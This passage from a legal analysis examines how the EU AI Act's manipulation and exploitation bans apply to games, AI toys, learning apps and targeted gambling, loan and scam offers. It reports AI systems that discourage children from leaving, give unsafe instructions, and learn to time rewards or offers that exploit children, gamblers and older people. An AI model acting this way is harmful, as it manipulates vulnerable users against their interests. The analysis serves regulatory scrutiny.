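TikTok's feed combines a recommender system with features that need no AI, such as infinite scroll. Games, learning apps and toys may rely even more on features without AI to bring people back, because designers used points, prizes and daily bonuses long before machine learning. To apply Article 5 to such a product, an authority has to find out which rewards an AI system controls.

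### Points, streaks and loot boxes

The simplest reward is a point for each finished task. A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used the product, and returns to zero after a missed day. Silverman and Barasch (2023) found in *On or Off Track* that people are more likely to continue an activity when an app shows them an unbroken streak than a broken one, because keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself. A learner with a 300-day streak in Italian may open the app just before midnight and choose the shortest lesson to keep the streak going.

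A loot box is a virtual package whose contents the player sees only after opening it, much like a lottery ticket. Some games give loot boxes away and others sell them, often for an in-game currency that players buy with real money.

AI can fit any of these rewards to the individual. When a model predicts that a player is about to quit, the game can make the next level easier, offer a discount or send a reminder. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system at the games company Electronic Arts. It estimated how likely players were to give up at each point in a game, and set the difficulty to keep them playing for as long as possible. Engagement rose by up to 9%, with no clear effect on the company's income. For someone who plays an hour a day, 9% more playing time would be about five extra minutes a day.

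### A reward every tenth play, or a one-in-ten chance

One game might give a reward on every tenth play, while another gives each play a 10% chance of a reward. Both give rewards equally often on average, but players experience them differently.

| | Reward every tenth play | 10% chance on each play |
|---|---|---|
| Average rewards after 20 plays | 2 | 2 |
| Players with no reward after 20 plays | None | 12% |
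| Players with four or more rewards after 20 plays | None | 13% |
| Chance that the play right after a reward also pays | 0% | 10% |

The 12% is the 90% chance of an empty play raised to the power of 20. The last row helps to explain why unpredictable rewards keep people playing. In the first game, a player who has just won knows that the next nine plays will bring nothing, so it is a good time to stop. The second game has no such moment, because every play has the same chance of winning.

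Ferster and Skinner (1957) studied reward schedules in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, mostly with pigeons. Birds that got food after a fixed number of pecks paused after each reward, while birds on an unpredictable schedule pecked quickly and hardly paused. Unpredictable rewards also make it harder to notice that the rewards have stopped. Lewis and Duncan (1956) let students play a slot machine and then stopped the payouts. Students who had won only some of the time kept playing longer than students who had won every time. Someone used to winning every time notices the change after one loss, but for someone used to winning one play in ten, ten losses in a row are not unusual.

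These experiments are good evidence that unpredictable rewards make behaviour persist, but they provide little evidence of harm because the tasks were short and the stakes small. People also work out rules and follow instructions, so their behaviour fits the schedules less closely than pigeons' behaviour does.

### A schedule fitted to each child

With a purely random schedule, the company loses unlucky players. Suppose Mia usually gives up after ten empty plays in a row, and Ben after twenty. If each play has a 10% chance of a reward, Mia has a 35% chance of getting nothing in her first ten plays, and Ben has a 12% chance of getting nothing in his first twenty.

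An AI system that has learned their habits can prevent this. It varies the gaps between rewards so that neither child sees a pattern, but keeps every gap below that child's limit. The gaps average eight plays for Mia and fourteen for Ben, so over 56 plays each, Mia gets seven rewards and Ben gets four. The total of 11 rewards in 112 plays is about what the random schedule would have given, but neither child reaches the point of quitting.

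This looks like luck to the children. If the game also displays a 10% chance for every play, that figure is false, and an authority could treat it as a deceptive technique. Even without the false figure, the authority could argue that the system exploits the children's age.

No published experiment seems to compare random rewards with personalised ones in children. The Electronic Arts result comes closest, but it concerns difficulty rather than rewards. How much longer Mia and Ben would play is therefore unknown.

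### Where fixed rules end and AI begins

The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people from the definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also exclude basic data processing that involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The definition covers systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. A system can meet the definition without continuing to learn after release, so a company cannot avoid the bans by training a model once and then leaving it unchanged.

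| Feature | How it decides | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Streak counter | Adds one for each day of use, for everyone | Probably not |
| Loot box with a 10% chance of a prize | Compares a random number with a fixed limit | Probably not |
| Level that gets easier after three failures | Follows a rule the designer wrote | Probably not |
| Reward timing fitted to each player | Learns what keeps each person playing | Yes |
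| Reminder selected for each user | Learns which messages get a response | Yes |

Game software that players call "AI" may not be AI in the legal sense. The European Commission's definition guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula, because it has learned nothing from data (paragraph 48). But the techniques they list as making something an AI system include search methods and reasoning from rules supplied by human experts (paragraph 39). It is hard to see why an old medical program built on doctors' rules should count while the chess program does not.

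Critics noticed this problem in the February 2025 version. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on a lawyers' blog, describes the treatment of human-written rules as contradictory, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made a similar complaint in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The adopted text still contains both passages.

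A games company could also argue that its model is too simple to count as AI. The European Commission excludes predictions that only repeat an average, such as a shop's estimate of daily sales, and some uses of well-established statistical methods such as logistic regression. That argument would work for a game that sends everyone a reminder at the average playing time. It is weak for a model that predicts when each player will quit and changes the game in response, even if the model uses a well-established method, because the excluded statistical systems mainly make calculations faster and are not used to decide how to treat people.

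Many products combine both kinds of feature. If an AI system chooses when to warn a child that her streak is about to end, the warning is an output of the system but the streak is not. The authority would then need to know how much the warning affects the child's behaviour. A company can measure this by sending some users the warning at a fixed time and comparing how often they return with how often other users do.

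If a product runs entirely on fixed rules, the bans probably do not apply, even if it has a counter that keeps a 12-year-old awake. This follows from the definition of an AI system, though it is odd if the aim is to protect children. Consumer law applies to such a counter with or without AI.

### The Guidelines' game with personalised rewards

In paragraph 105 of its Guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission describes a game that analyses each child's behaviour and preferences to create personalised and unpredictable rewards, which encourage excessive play and compulsive use. The Commission treats this as a case for the exploitation ban, and Mia and Ben's game would be close to this example.

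The game is an AI system if a model does the analysis. The game uses the weak self-control and preference for immediate rewards that come with the players' age. The authority would still have to show a substantial change in behaviour, such as playing past midnight on most school nights. Five extra minutes a day would not be enough.

The possible harms include lost sleep, lack of exercise, worse eyesight, trouble concentrating, poor school results and social difficulties. The Commission has long-lasting effects in mind, some of which may continue into adulthood. A short-term problem that most children have at some point, such as a day of tiredness, is not significant harm.

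It offers little evidence that reward schedules cause such effects. Paragraph 116 links "addictive" schedules aimed at young users to anxiety, depression, eating disorders and self-harm, but the study it cites is a meta-analysis of social media use and depressive symptoms, which did not test rewards in games. An authority would need evidence from the game itself, such as how late children played before and after the company turned on personalisation.

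The company might answer, as Character Technologies and TikTok could, that it treats players of all ages alike, but that answer is weaker for this game because a system that looks for each player's limit will also find and use limits that result from being nine years old. An authority could check whether the system gives children different rewards from adults and whether those rewards have a stronger effect on children.

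### A toy that sets risky challenges

Paragraph 105 also describes an AI toy that keeps children interested by setting them increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture, exploring high shelves or handling sharp objects. Children who complete the challenges get digital rewards and praise. The Bundesnetzagentur uses the toy as one of its two examples of the exploitation ban.

The toy case is easier to prove than the game case. If the toy prompts a child to climb and the child falls and breaks an arm, the injury is plainly a significant harm, and linking it to the toy doesn't require months of data. The toy exploits children's curiosity and their wish for rewards, while an adult would find its prompts easy to resist.

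A toy could start behaving like this without anyone planning it. If it learns from how long children play, and a dare to climb the bookcase keeps a five-year-old playing longer than a request to draw a cat, it will set more dares. A provider can foresee and prevent this, for example by letting the toy choose only from challenges that people have checked.

A toy that plays 20 recorded dares in a fixed order would be just as dangerous, but it would probably not be an AI system, so product safety law would have to cover it.

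### When rewards support learning and play

The Commission says in both examples that it does not want to ban AI toys, games or learning apps in general. In paragraph 121, it lists AI systems that support children in learning and games among those that, if properly designed and used, do not exploit vulnerabilities and are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Permitted products may use many of the same techniques. A maths app can award points, give a surprise reward for solving a difficult problem and adjust the difficulty to each pupil. An authority would have to look at what the system learns to increase and how it affects the child to tell a permitted app from a banned one.

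One hypothetical maths app learns which problems a pupil could not solve today but can solve next week, and suggests a break after 20 minutes. Another learns that children play longest when they lack one piece of a prize, so it withholds the last piece late in the evening. The second app might also raise test scores, but its educational purpose would not protect the provider if users regularly lost sleep and their health suffered. The first app could be annoying or teach badly and still be far from breaching Article 5.

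### TikTok Lite's points

TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain in April 2024. Its reward programme gave users points for tasks such as watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends. The programme was meant for adults, who could exchange points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own coins, according to *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024). The Commission suspected that TikTok had no effective age checks, so children might also take part, according to its announcement in To Vima, *Commission opens proceedings focusing on TikTok Lite*.

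TikTok launched the TikTok Lite Rewards programme without first submitting a risk assessment, which the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires for new features that may seriously affect systemic risks. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024, and TikTok suspended the programme two days later. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal, and the Commission made these promises legally binding on 5 August. The case took 105 days and was the first the Commission closed under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

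There is no public evidence that AI decided how many points a user earned, and the programme could have worked with a fixed number of points for each task. A recommender system probably chose the videos that users watched for points, as in the ordinary app. The Commission was concerned about the programme's addictive effect and did not have to separate the effect of the recommender system from that of the points. It established that the programme might encourage addictive behaviour and that TikTok had not assessed the risk, but not that anyone had become addicted.

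Article 5 began to apply six months after the withdrawal, so no authority could have used it against the programme. If TikTok brought the programme back, breaking its promise would breach the DSA, and that would be much easier to prove than exploitation under Article 5.

### Star Stable and other games

Star Stable Online is a Swedish horse-riding game with many young players. A Swedish consumer organisation complained about the game's virtual currency and marketing in March 2024, according to BEUC's *Consumer authorities take welcomed first steps against suspected unfair practices* (2025). A year later the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network, in which national authorities enforce EU consumer law together, took action against the company behind the game.

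The European Commission's *Social media, online games and search engines* lists four practices to which the network objected. Advertisements urged children to buy, or to persuade adults to buy for them. Time-limited offers put children under pressure. The game did not explain its currency clearly enough for children, who could spend more than they intended. The company also failed to ensure that influencers disclosed their advertising and avoided unduly influencing children. The network asked the company to respond and propose remedies. As of April 2026, the Commission had not listed an outcome.

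The authorities did not mention AI, and nothing public shows that Star Stable used a model to time offers for each child. An offer that ends on Sunday for everyone follows a fixed rule, so it would fall outside Article 5 however much it worries an eight-year-old. Article 5 could apply if a model chose when to show each child the offer, such as just after her friends had bought the same horse. Even then, spending 10 euros of pocket money would not be significant harm. Emptying a parent's account might be, because the exploitation ban also covers harm to another person.

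On 30 September 2026 the CPC Network began coordinated action involving nine more companies, including the makers of *Candy Crush Saga*, *Minecraft* and *Clash of Clans*. The Brussels Times' *EU probes gaming firms as concerns mount over virtual currency practices* (2026) reports that the authorities want games to show prices in real money and stop pushing players to buy more virtual currency than they need. The network's statement also covers loot boxes and other variable rewards, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Video Games Europe hits back at EU watchdog* (2026).

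Two industry associations reject the network's claim that in-game currencies are "digital representations of value", and say they have been asking for the legal basis of that claim since spring 2025. If the authorities resolve the legal uncertainty, the associations offer clearer prices, refunds within 48 hours for completely unused currency bundles, and repayment when minors buy without permission. These offers would limit what children spend but would not change how a game times its rewards.

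A separate action concerns Activision Blizzard's *Diablo Immortal* and *Call of Duty Mobile*. It is more likely than the other action to produce evidence about AI, because the authorities are also examining how the company collects players' personal data. A company needs such data to personalise rewards, but collecting the data does not prove that the company uses it that way.

### Duolingo's streaks and reminders

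The language app Duolingo is better documented, because the company has described its systems. Its streak only counts days, but AI chooses its reminders. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, the company used to pick each reminder at random from a pool of tested messages, before it built an AI system to find the best one for each user each day.

Duolingo's notification system is a "bandit algorithm". It tries different messages, records which lead to a lesson, and sends the successful ones more often while still trying others. Yancey and Settles of Duolingo report in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020) that it increased daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with a strong earlier method. IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn* describes another AI system, Birdbrain, which matches lessons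 to each learner's level.

Duolingo uses AI to bring people back, but neither ban seems to apply. The average effect is far too small for material distortion, though a few users could respond strongly. A short Spanish lesson is also normally good for the person who does it. Evidence is missing on whether some of those few users, especially children, lose sleep or become seriously anxious about their streak, and whether the reminders make this worse.

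Duolingo also limits its algorithm to messages the company has tested. The algorithm might learn that guilt works well on a particular user, but it cannot generate a crueller message. A toy that runs on a language model generates new sentences, so its maker has to control much more.

### Toys that talk

In late 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four AI toys for its toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). When testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving, according to an extract in FlowingData (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* adds that toys expressed sadness when a child tried to stop playing, and that parents had few or no controls.

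Kumma, a plush bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had the weakest safeguards. Combs (2025) reports that the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and that some of its conversations about sex lasted more than ten minutes. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy changed the toy after an internal audit.

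Even after one company was suspended, PIRG reported in March 2026 that it had found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models, despite policies that class the models as unsuitable for children. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG's researchers built a teddy bear chatbot in 15 minutes and found that major AI companies asked toy developers only for an email address and a credit card.

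These toys clearly use AI, whereas that is in doubt for TikTok Lite and Star Stable. It is harder to show exploitation and harm. Kumma's instructions for lighting matches could lead to a serious burn, but the tests do not show that the toy used a child's curiosity or wish for praise to get the child to light one. If Kumma had dared a child to light a match and promised a reward, the case would have closely resembled the Commission's example.

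Toys that discourage children from leaving come closer to exploitation, but a few more minutes of play are not significant harm, just as they are not when companion apps plead with users to stay. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if a toy learned which pleas worked best on a particular child and regularly kept that child from sleeping or playing with others.

The tests cannot establish any of this. PIRG's researchers talked to the toys without children, so the results show what a toy may say but not how children respond over weeks. No public test shows that a toy fits its rewards to a particular child. In January 2026, the US children's media organisation Common Sense Media (2026) nevertheless advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged five and under, and to be extremely cautious with those aged 6 to 12. Parents can reasonably follow that advice without proof of harm,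 but an authority would need more evidence. It could start by asking toy makers for recordings of children trying to stop playing.

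## Personalised offers aimed at gamblers, people in debt and older people

A targeted offer is an advert, bonus or price that software selects for a particular person. Most are harmless, and some save people money. They become a problem under Article 5 when the people most likely to accept an offer are the least able to afford or refuse it. The harm is usually lost money, whereas with games and toys it is more likely to be lost sleep or an injury.

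### How a system finds vulnerable people without looking for them

To target offers, a company trains a model on customer records, such as what each person bought, how much they spent and which messages they opened. The model predicts how likely each customer is to respond to an offer, and the company sends it to those with the highest predicted likelihood. The company then adds their responses to the data for the next round of offers.

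Suppose a betting company has 10,000 customers, of whom 300 have a gambling problem, but it does not know which ones. It sends everyone a free bet. People with a gambling problem accept 40% of the time and everyone else 5% of the time. The company then sends each new free bet only to the people who accepted the previous one. All the numbers are invented.

| | People who get the offer | People among them with a gambling problem | Share |
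|---|---|---|---|
| First free bet | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Second free bet | 605 | 120 | 20% |
| Third free bet | 72 | 48 | 67% |

By the third offer, two thirds of the recipients have a gambling problem, although the data doesn't show who has one. This happens because the company selected people who respond, and people who can't resist a bet respond more often. The effect would probably be weaker in reality, because some people without a gambling problem accept every free bet. But it could be stronger if the model predicted how much people will spend, since people who can't stop tend to spend more.

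The same can happen with other products. People who are behind with their rent are more likely than people with savings to click on an advert for instant cash, so a model trained on clicks will show them that advert more often.

### Sky Betting's profile of a problem gambler

A British lawsuit revealed how the online betting company Sky Betting and Gaming targeted its marketing. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, sued over the company's use of his data and its marketing to him between 2017 and 2019. He had a gambling problem, which he had overcome by early 2019. He lost more than £45,000 over ten years, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*.

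The company held about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, such as their favourite time of day for gambling. Its models predicted, for example, whether someone who bet on sport before matches would also bet during them, or whether a bingo player would try side games. Other models flagged customers who were unusually active on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them. RTM received emails with bonuses, suggestions for new products and reminders of how much he could have won.

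Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the marketing team tracked how customers responded, which the High Court called a "continuous feedback loop". The company's models classified RTM as a "high-value" customer. The company also had a system that stopped marketing to people at high risk, but it never flagged RTM, because his means were so modest that he could not reach its financial limits even by gambling all the money he could get. For example, an alarm set at monthly losses of £5,000 (an invented figure) would never go off for someone who earns £1,800 a month and loses all of it. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

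On 23 January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent, but found that his addiction had impaired his ability to choose, so he had not validly consented. A spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company fundamentally disagreed and had significantly changed its controls over the previous six years.

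The Court of Appeal allowed the company's appeal on all five grounds on 21 April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), Lord Justice Warby explained that consent is an outward signal, such as ticking a box. A court must judge objectively whether that signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person's addiction is irrelevant even if the company knew about it. Otherwise, he reasoned, no company could be sure that its customers had validly consented. The court also found that the company had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and that there was no evidence it had used cookies for the marketing RTM complained of.

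The case must return to the High Court because RTM's claim that the company used his data unfairly hasn't been decided. Warby suggested that processing might be unfair if a company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised a customer's ability to choose. On 28 September 2026, RTM received partial permission for a further appeal, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The issues he raised include whether consent is purely objective.

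The courts decided the case under data protection law, not the AI Act, which did not exist when the company sent the emails. The appeal ruling is of limited help to a company under Article 5, because the exploitation ban expressly depends on the vulnerabilities that the Court of Appeal considered irrelevant to consent.

Ticking a consent box would not necessarily make such marketing lawful persuasion either. In paragraph 130 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that people who consent to persuasion know about the attempt to influence them. The Court of Appeal concluded that RTM had agreed to receive marketing, most likely by ticking a box, but the High Court had accepted that he was "genuinely astounded" to learn how the company had used his behaviour to target him.

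### Is gambling addiction a protected vulnerability?

The European Commission does not mention gambling when it explains the exploitation ban. An authority could try to apply that ban to offers aimed at gamblers by treating gambling addiction as a disability or by relying on the gambler's economic situation. If neither argument worked, it would have to use the manipulation ban.

Gambling disorder is a recognised psychiatric diagnosis, and the EU definition of disability includes long-term mental impairments. Unlike the Americans with Disabilities Act, the EU definition does not expressly exclude compulsive gambling. An addiction that has kept someone from working or taking part in family life for years could therefore qualify, though a few weekends of reckless gambling would not. If the addiction qualifies, exploitation is easier to show than for many other mental illnesses, because a betting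 offer directly uses the urge that the illness causes.

The debts that addiction causes may count as a social or economic situation, though the addiction itself does not. The Commission gives over-indebtedness as an example of such a situation, so the ban could apply if a system learned that people with unpaid bills respond to the promise of winning their money back. A rich gambler would get no protection this way, and other gamblers would get it only once they were deep in debt.

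For everyone else, an authority would have to find a manipulative technique. An openly advertised free bet for all customers is ordinary marketing. The case for finding manipulation is much stronger if a system learns to send a bonus minutes after a heavy loss, or on the eighth day after a regular customer has stopped betting, because people trying to quit give in at those times. Like a companion app's plea to stay, such a bonus can be manipulative even if the gambler recognises the tactic.

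Sky Betting's models would probably count as an AI system if they learned their predictions from customers' past behaviour. An authority could argue that the company should have foreseen the harm, since its witnesses accepted that its valuable customers might also be the ones at risk. The authority would still have to show that the offers substantially changed how much vulnerable customers gambled.

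### Meta's internal documents on scam adverts

Betting companies at least sell what they advertise, but personalisation can also deliver fraudulent adverts. In November 2025 the Reuters journalists Horwitz and Tham reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, about scam adverts.

The British consumer organisation Which? reports that, according to the documents, users were shown an estimated 15 billion scam adverts a day. Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or 16 billion dollars, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach.

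Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher, according to the Reuters report, as reprinted in Gulf Times. If the probability was lower but the advertiser was still a likely scammer, Meta charged it more for adverts as a deterrent.

A high threshold protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans, but it lets many dishonest ones stay. If the systems gave 100 advertisers a 90% probability of fraud and those estimates were accurate on average, about 90 would be scammers, and Meta would ban none of them. Higher advert prices may not deter all scammers. A scammer who takes 20,000 euros from each victim can pay far more for an advert than a shop that earns 20 euros from each sale.

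The documents also say that users who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system is designed to match adverts to people's interests. Suppose a retired man clicks on a fake investment advert. The system treats the click as a sign that he is interested in investing and shows him similar adverts, some from other scammers. It can do this without detecting that the first advert was a fraud or that he believed it.

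This is reporting on leaked documents, not a ruling under the AI Act or any other law. An authority applying the manipulation ban to Meta would have to address the fact that scammers wrote the deceptive messages and Meta's system only chose who saw them. It could be a technique in its own right to use an AI system to deliver a deception to the people most likely to believe it, but the Guidelines do not settle this.

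Whether the exploitation ban applies would depend on who keeps clicking on scam adverts. If Meta's records showed that older users kept clicking because they found scams harder to recognise, and that many lost their savings, Meta could be exploiting their age by leaving the system unchanged. This argument again relies on the analogy with known discrimination in paragraph 110. Meta could answer that it personalises everyone's adverts in the same way and takes action against scams. The authority would then need to check whether that action reduced the number of scam adverts shown to people who had already clicked on one.

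### Predatory loans in poor districts

In paragraph 110, the European Commission describes an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people who live in low-income postcodes and are in a dire financial situation. The algorithm exploits the despair they may feel and causes them significant financial harm. Advertising a fair loan in the same postcodes would not be enough to breach the ban on exploitation, even if the algorithm chose those postcodes because people there need credit.

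The Commission says in paragraph 133 that banks do not exploit vulnerabilities when they lawfully use a client's age or economic situation in systems designed to protect and support vulnerable people. A bank might, for example, use signs of debt to offer a longer repayment period. A lender that used the same signs to find people desperate enough to accept a ruinous interest rate could breach the ban.

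Pricing can also exploit poverty. Paragraph 117 includes AI systems that charge people on lower incomes more for the same key services, such as insurance, which leaves them less money for emergencies. Insurers often have legitimate reasons to charge people different prices, for instance because burglaries are more common in one district than in another. It would be different if a model raised poor customers' prices because it had learned that they rarely have the time or internet access to compare offers. An extra 3 euros a month would hardly be significant harm, but an increase that forced a family to give up its cover could be.

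Paragraph 111 excludes information that is too general to connect a system with a protected group, such as a person's phone model or travel habits. Many people with cheap phones are not poor, and many who never travel prefer to stay at home.

But a model can combine hundreds of such details, and together they may identify people in severe debt far better than any one of them does. The Commission excludes these characteristics on the grounds that they do not determine whether someone is in a specific social or economic situation. That reason no longer holds if nine out of ten people the model selects are over-indebted. An authority should therefore examine the people a system selects as well as the data it uses. If the share of over-indebted people is about the same among those selected as among all customers, the company has a good defence against the claim that the system singles them out.

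### Scams and costly policies for older people

Paragraph 106 gives the example of AI systems that use deceptive personalised offers or scams to exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity, and that are likely to cause them significant financial harm. Paragraph 117 adds the examples of expensive medical treatments, unnecessary insurance policies and deceptive investment schemes, which can cost people their savings and leave them in debt and distress.

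Suppose an AI system learns that some customers over 80 buy a second funeral policy because they have forgotten the first, and offers them a third. Every statement in the offer may be true, but the seller profits from their failing memory. The exploitation ban could apply if the payments used up money they needed for food or heating.

The authority has to show that the system exploits a weakness that comes with age; advertising to older people is not enough. A company may show adverts for stairlifts only to people over 75, because many of them find stairs difficult, and they can judge the product as well as anyone else. The Commission notes that scammers and marketers may exploit older people's isolation to make manipulation more effective.

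### Timing a higher price by emotion

An offer can also target a moment of weakness in someone who belongs to no protected group. For example, paragraph 129 contains the European Commission's example of manipulation in which shoppers' emotions are secretly read to time higher prices. By contrast, the ordinary personalised advertising in paragraph 133 only uses people's preferences to choose what to show them.

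An online travel agency that knows a customer likes Portugal and shows her flights to Lisbon is doing ordinary advertising. If it detects from her voice or face that she is anxious about missing her mother's operation and raises the fare, it uses her distress against her. The agency could do the same without detecting emotions. A model trained on past sales might learn that people who search for the same flight five times in ten minutes will pay almost anything, and charge them more. The effect on the customer is the same even if the model never labels her as anxious, so it would make little sense to treat only the emotion-detecting system as manipulative.

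Detecting emotions is not always manipulative. The Commission accepts a system that analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support (paragraph 129). It also describes a music platform that infers users' moods and recommends matching songs, while avoiding too many depressing ones (paragraph 134). The platform falls outside the bans because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

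The harm requirement would also exclude many manipulative prices from the manipulation ban. Paying 60 euros too much for a flight, for example, rarely causes serious harm. As with adverts inside chatbots, the ban becomes more relevant when the system sells something that can ruin a person financially, such as a large loan or a high-risk investment.

### Why lost money is easier to prove

Psychological harm builds up slowly, and the European Commission accepts in paragraph 88 that it is difficult to measure. Financial harm is easier to measure, because a bank statement shows how much a person lost and when. With a scam advert, an authority may be able to trace each step from the advert to the click to the payment, and nearly all the money counts as a loss because the victim gets nothing in return.

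Gambling losses are harder to attribute to marketing, since a customer might have lost the money anyway. Companies can measure the effect of offers by withholding them from a randomly chosen group. If customers who get offers lose an average of 400 euros a month and the others lose 250, the offers account for 150 euros of the average monthly loss. A marketing department may already have made this comparison to check whether its campaigns are profitable. An authority could ask for the results and repeat the calculation for the heaviest gamblers, for whom the difference may be much larger.

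No court has made such a calculation for RTM. The High Court postponed the question of compensation, so nobody has decided how much of his losses the marketing caused. He reportedly lost £45,000 over ten years, or about £375 a month. Losing that much could put someone on a low wage behind with the rent but might barely affect a wealthy person, so an authority has to compare losses with what each person could afford.

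Lasting financial harm also depends on whether and how quickly people get their money back. If a bank refunds a scam victim within a week, the harm may be small, but a pensioner who waits two years for a refund may have sold her home by then.

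## Which legal conditions decide the cases

The seven kinds of product differ in how much damage they might do and in how much an authority could prove. A scam advert leaves bank records, but the only evidence of harm from a feed or a chatbot may be that a teenager is tired. The table rates the products on the public evidence, and its last column gives the legal condition that a case would most likely fail to meet.

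| Case | Technique or vulnerability | Distortion | Harm | Causal link | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps for adults | Strong: pleas to stay, a push towards paid romance | Proven, but small on average | Unmeasured for the heaviest users | Thin beyond longer chats | Significant harm |
| Companion chatbots used by children | Age, if the provider knew of its young users and the danger | Stored chats could show it | Serious in the American lawsuits | Disputed, because of other possible causes | Causal link |
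| General assistants | Learned flattery, unless incidental | Unmeasured | Serious in some alleged cases | Hard to find in long conversations | Material distortion |
| Therapy chatbots | Often missing, since bad advice is not manipulation | Likely if users follow the advice | Serious for ill users | Often short, from advice to injury | Technique |
| TikTok's feed, for minors | Age, if the ranking affects minors differently | Late-night use | Serious for a few | Mixed up with the videos and infinite scroll | Causal link |
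| Games, learning apps and toys | Age, where a model sets the rewards | Unmeasured for personalised rewards | Injuries from toys, lost sleep from games | Short for toys, long for games | AI system |
| Targeted offers | Clear for old age and debt, doubtful for gambling | Measurable by withholding offers | Measurable in money | Short for scams, longer for gambling | Protected vulnerability |

The seven cases fail on six different conditions, so no single amendment to Article 5 would bring them all within the bans. Dropping "significant" from "significant harm" would help an authority act against companion apps for adults, but the authority would still have to show that the app impaired its users' ability to decide. The change would make no difference to a game that times its rewards by a fixed rule, or to a therapy chatbot that gives bad advice without manipulating anyone. The companies hold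 most of the missing evidence, so the ratings could change quickly if it became available.

### Why the same feature can be lawful in one product and suspect in another

Most of these products learn from what users respond to. That learning helps to show that a product is an AI system, a point on which the case against many games is weak. It also makes it harder for a provider to call manipulation incidental, and personalisation allows an authority to examine specific users instead of an average one. But learning what works is not manipulation in itself. Duolingo's algorithm learns which reminder gets a person to open the app, which usually leads to a short language lesson. A betting company's model could learn by the same method that a customer gives in on the eighth day without a bet, and the customer could lose a month's rent.

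Pleas to stay, autoplay and warnings about losing a streak make it harder to stop using a product, so they are mainly relevant to the distortion condition. But a delay can also protect the user. For example, a therapy chatbot might write "please don't go yet" to keep a suicidal user in the conversation until a crisis line answers. If a companion app writes the same words every night to someone who wants to sleep, the delay benefits only the company.

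Human-like warmth matters to the technique condition because it can deceive people about what a character is, and to the harm condition because it can make them dependent. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger bond with the therapy chatbot improved more. Replika's character is also warm, but the app charges for the next stage of the relationship. Whether a feature is lawful therefore depends largely on who uses it and how it affects them.

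### Is "significant harm" too high a bar?

The AI Act does not require physical harm. In paragraph 90, the European Commission gives anxiety and depression caused by addictive design as examples of psychological harm. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that the harm condition often excludes psychological harm, and they want the Act to recognise damage from dependence and emotional manipulation "without the prerequisite of physical harm". However, the consumer groups' own legal analysis accepts that psychological harm counts.

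Their complaint is stronger as a criticism of the Commission's choice of examples. The adult companion app in paragraph 88 may lead to suicidal behaviour or danger to others, so a provider can argue that much milder harm is not serious enough for the ban to apply.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) raise a different objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They point out that harm can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold, which makes it hard to prove. They compare this with domestic abuse, where English law came to cover "coercive control", a lasting pattern of domination, because laws against separate assaults did not capture it.

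Under the Guidelines, authorities should consider cumulative effects, which answers part of this objection. The European Commission drew this approach partly from rulings on nature conservation. One of them, *Waddenvereniging* (2004), concerned yearly licences for cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected area where damage can build up from season to season. The same reasoning suits a chatbot that keeps its user awake for an extra half hour every night, if the total effect is serious.

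Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that legislators consider tests that do not depend on harm. Canadian privacy law, for example, allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. An authority applying a similar test could stop an app from selling affection to distressed users without proving that anyone had become ill. But companies would find it harder to know in advance what the law forbids, a serious drawback for a ban that carries the Act's highest fines.

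*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, leaves open whether the apps' dark patterns count as banned techniques, but proposes that the EU classify AI services with a strong potential for forming relationships as high-risk. Providers would then have to assess safety before launch and report incidents afterwards, which would produce much of the evidence authorities now lack. But the Commission can add high-risk uses only within eight areas the Act already lists, such as employment and education. Companionship is not one of them, so the change would probably need new legislation.

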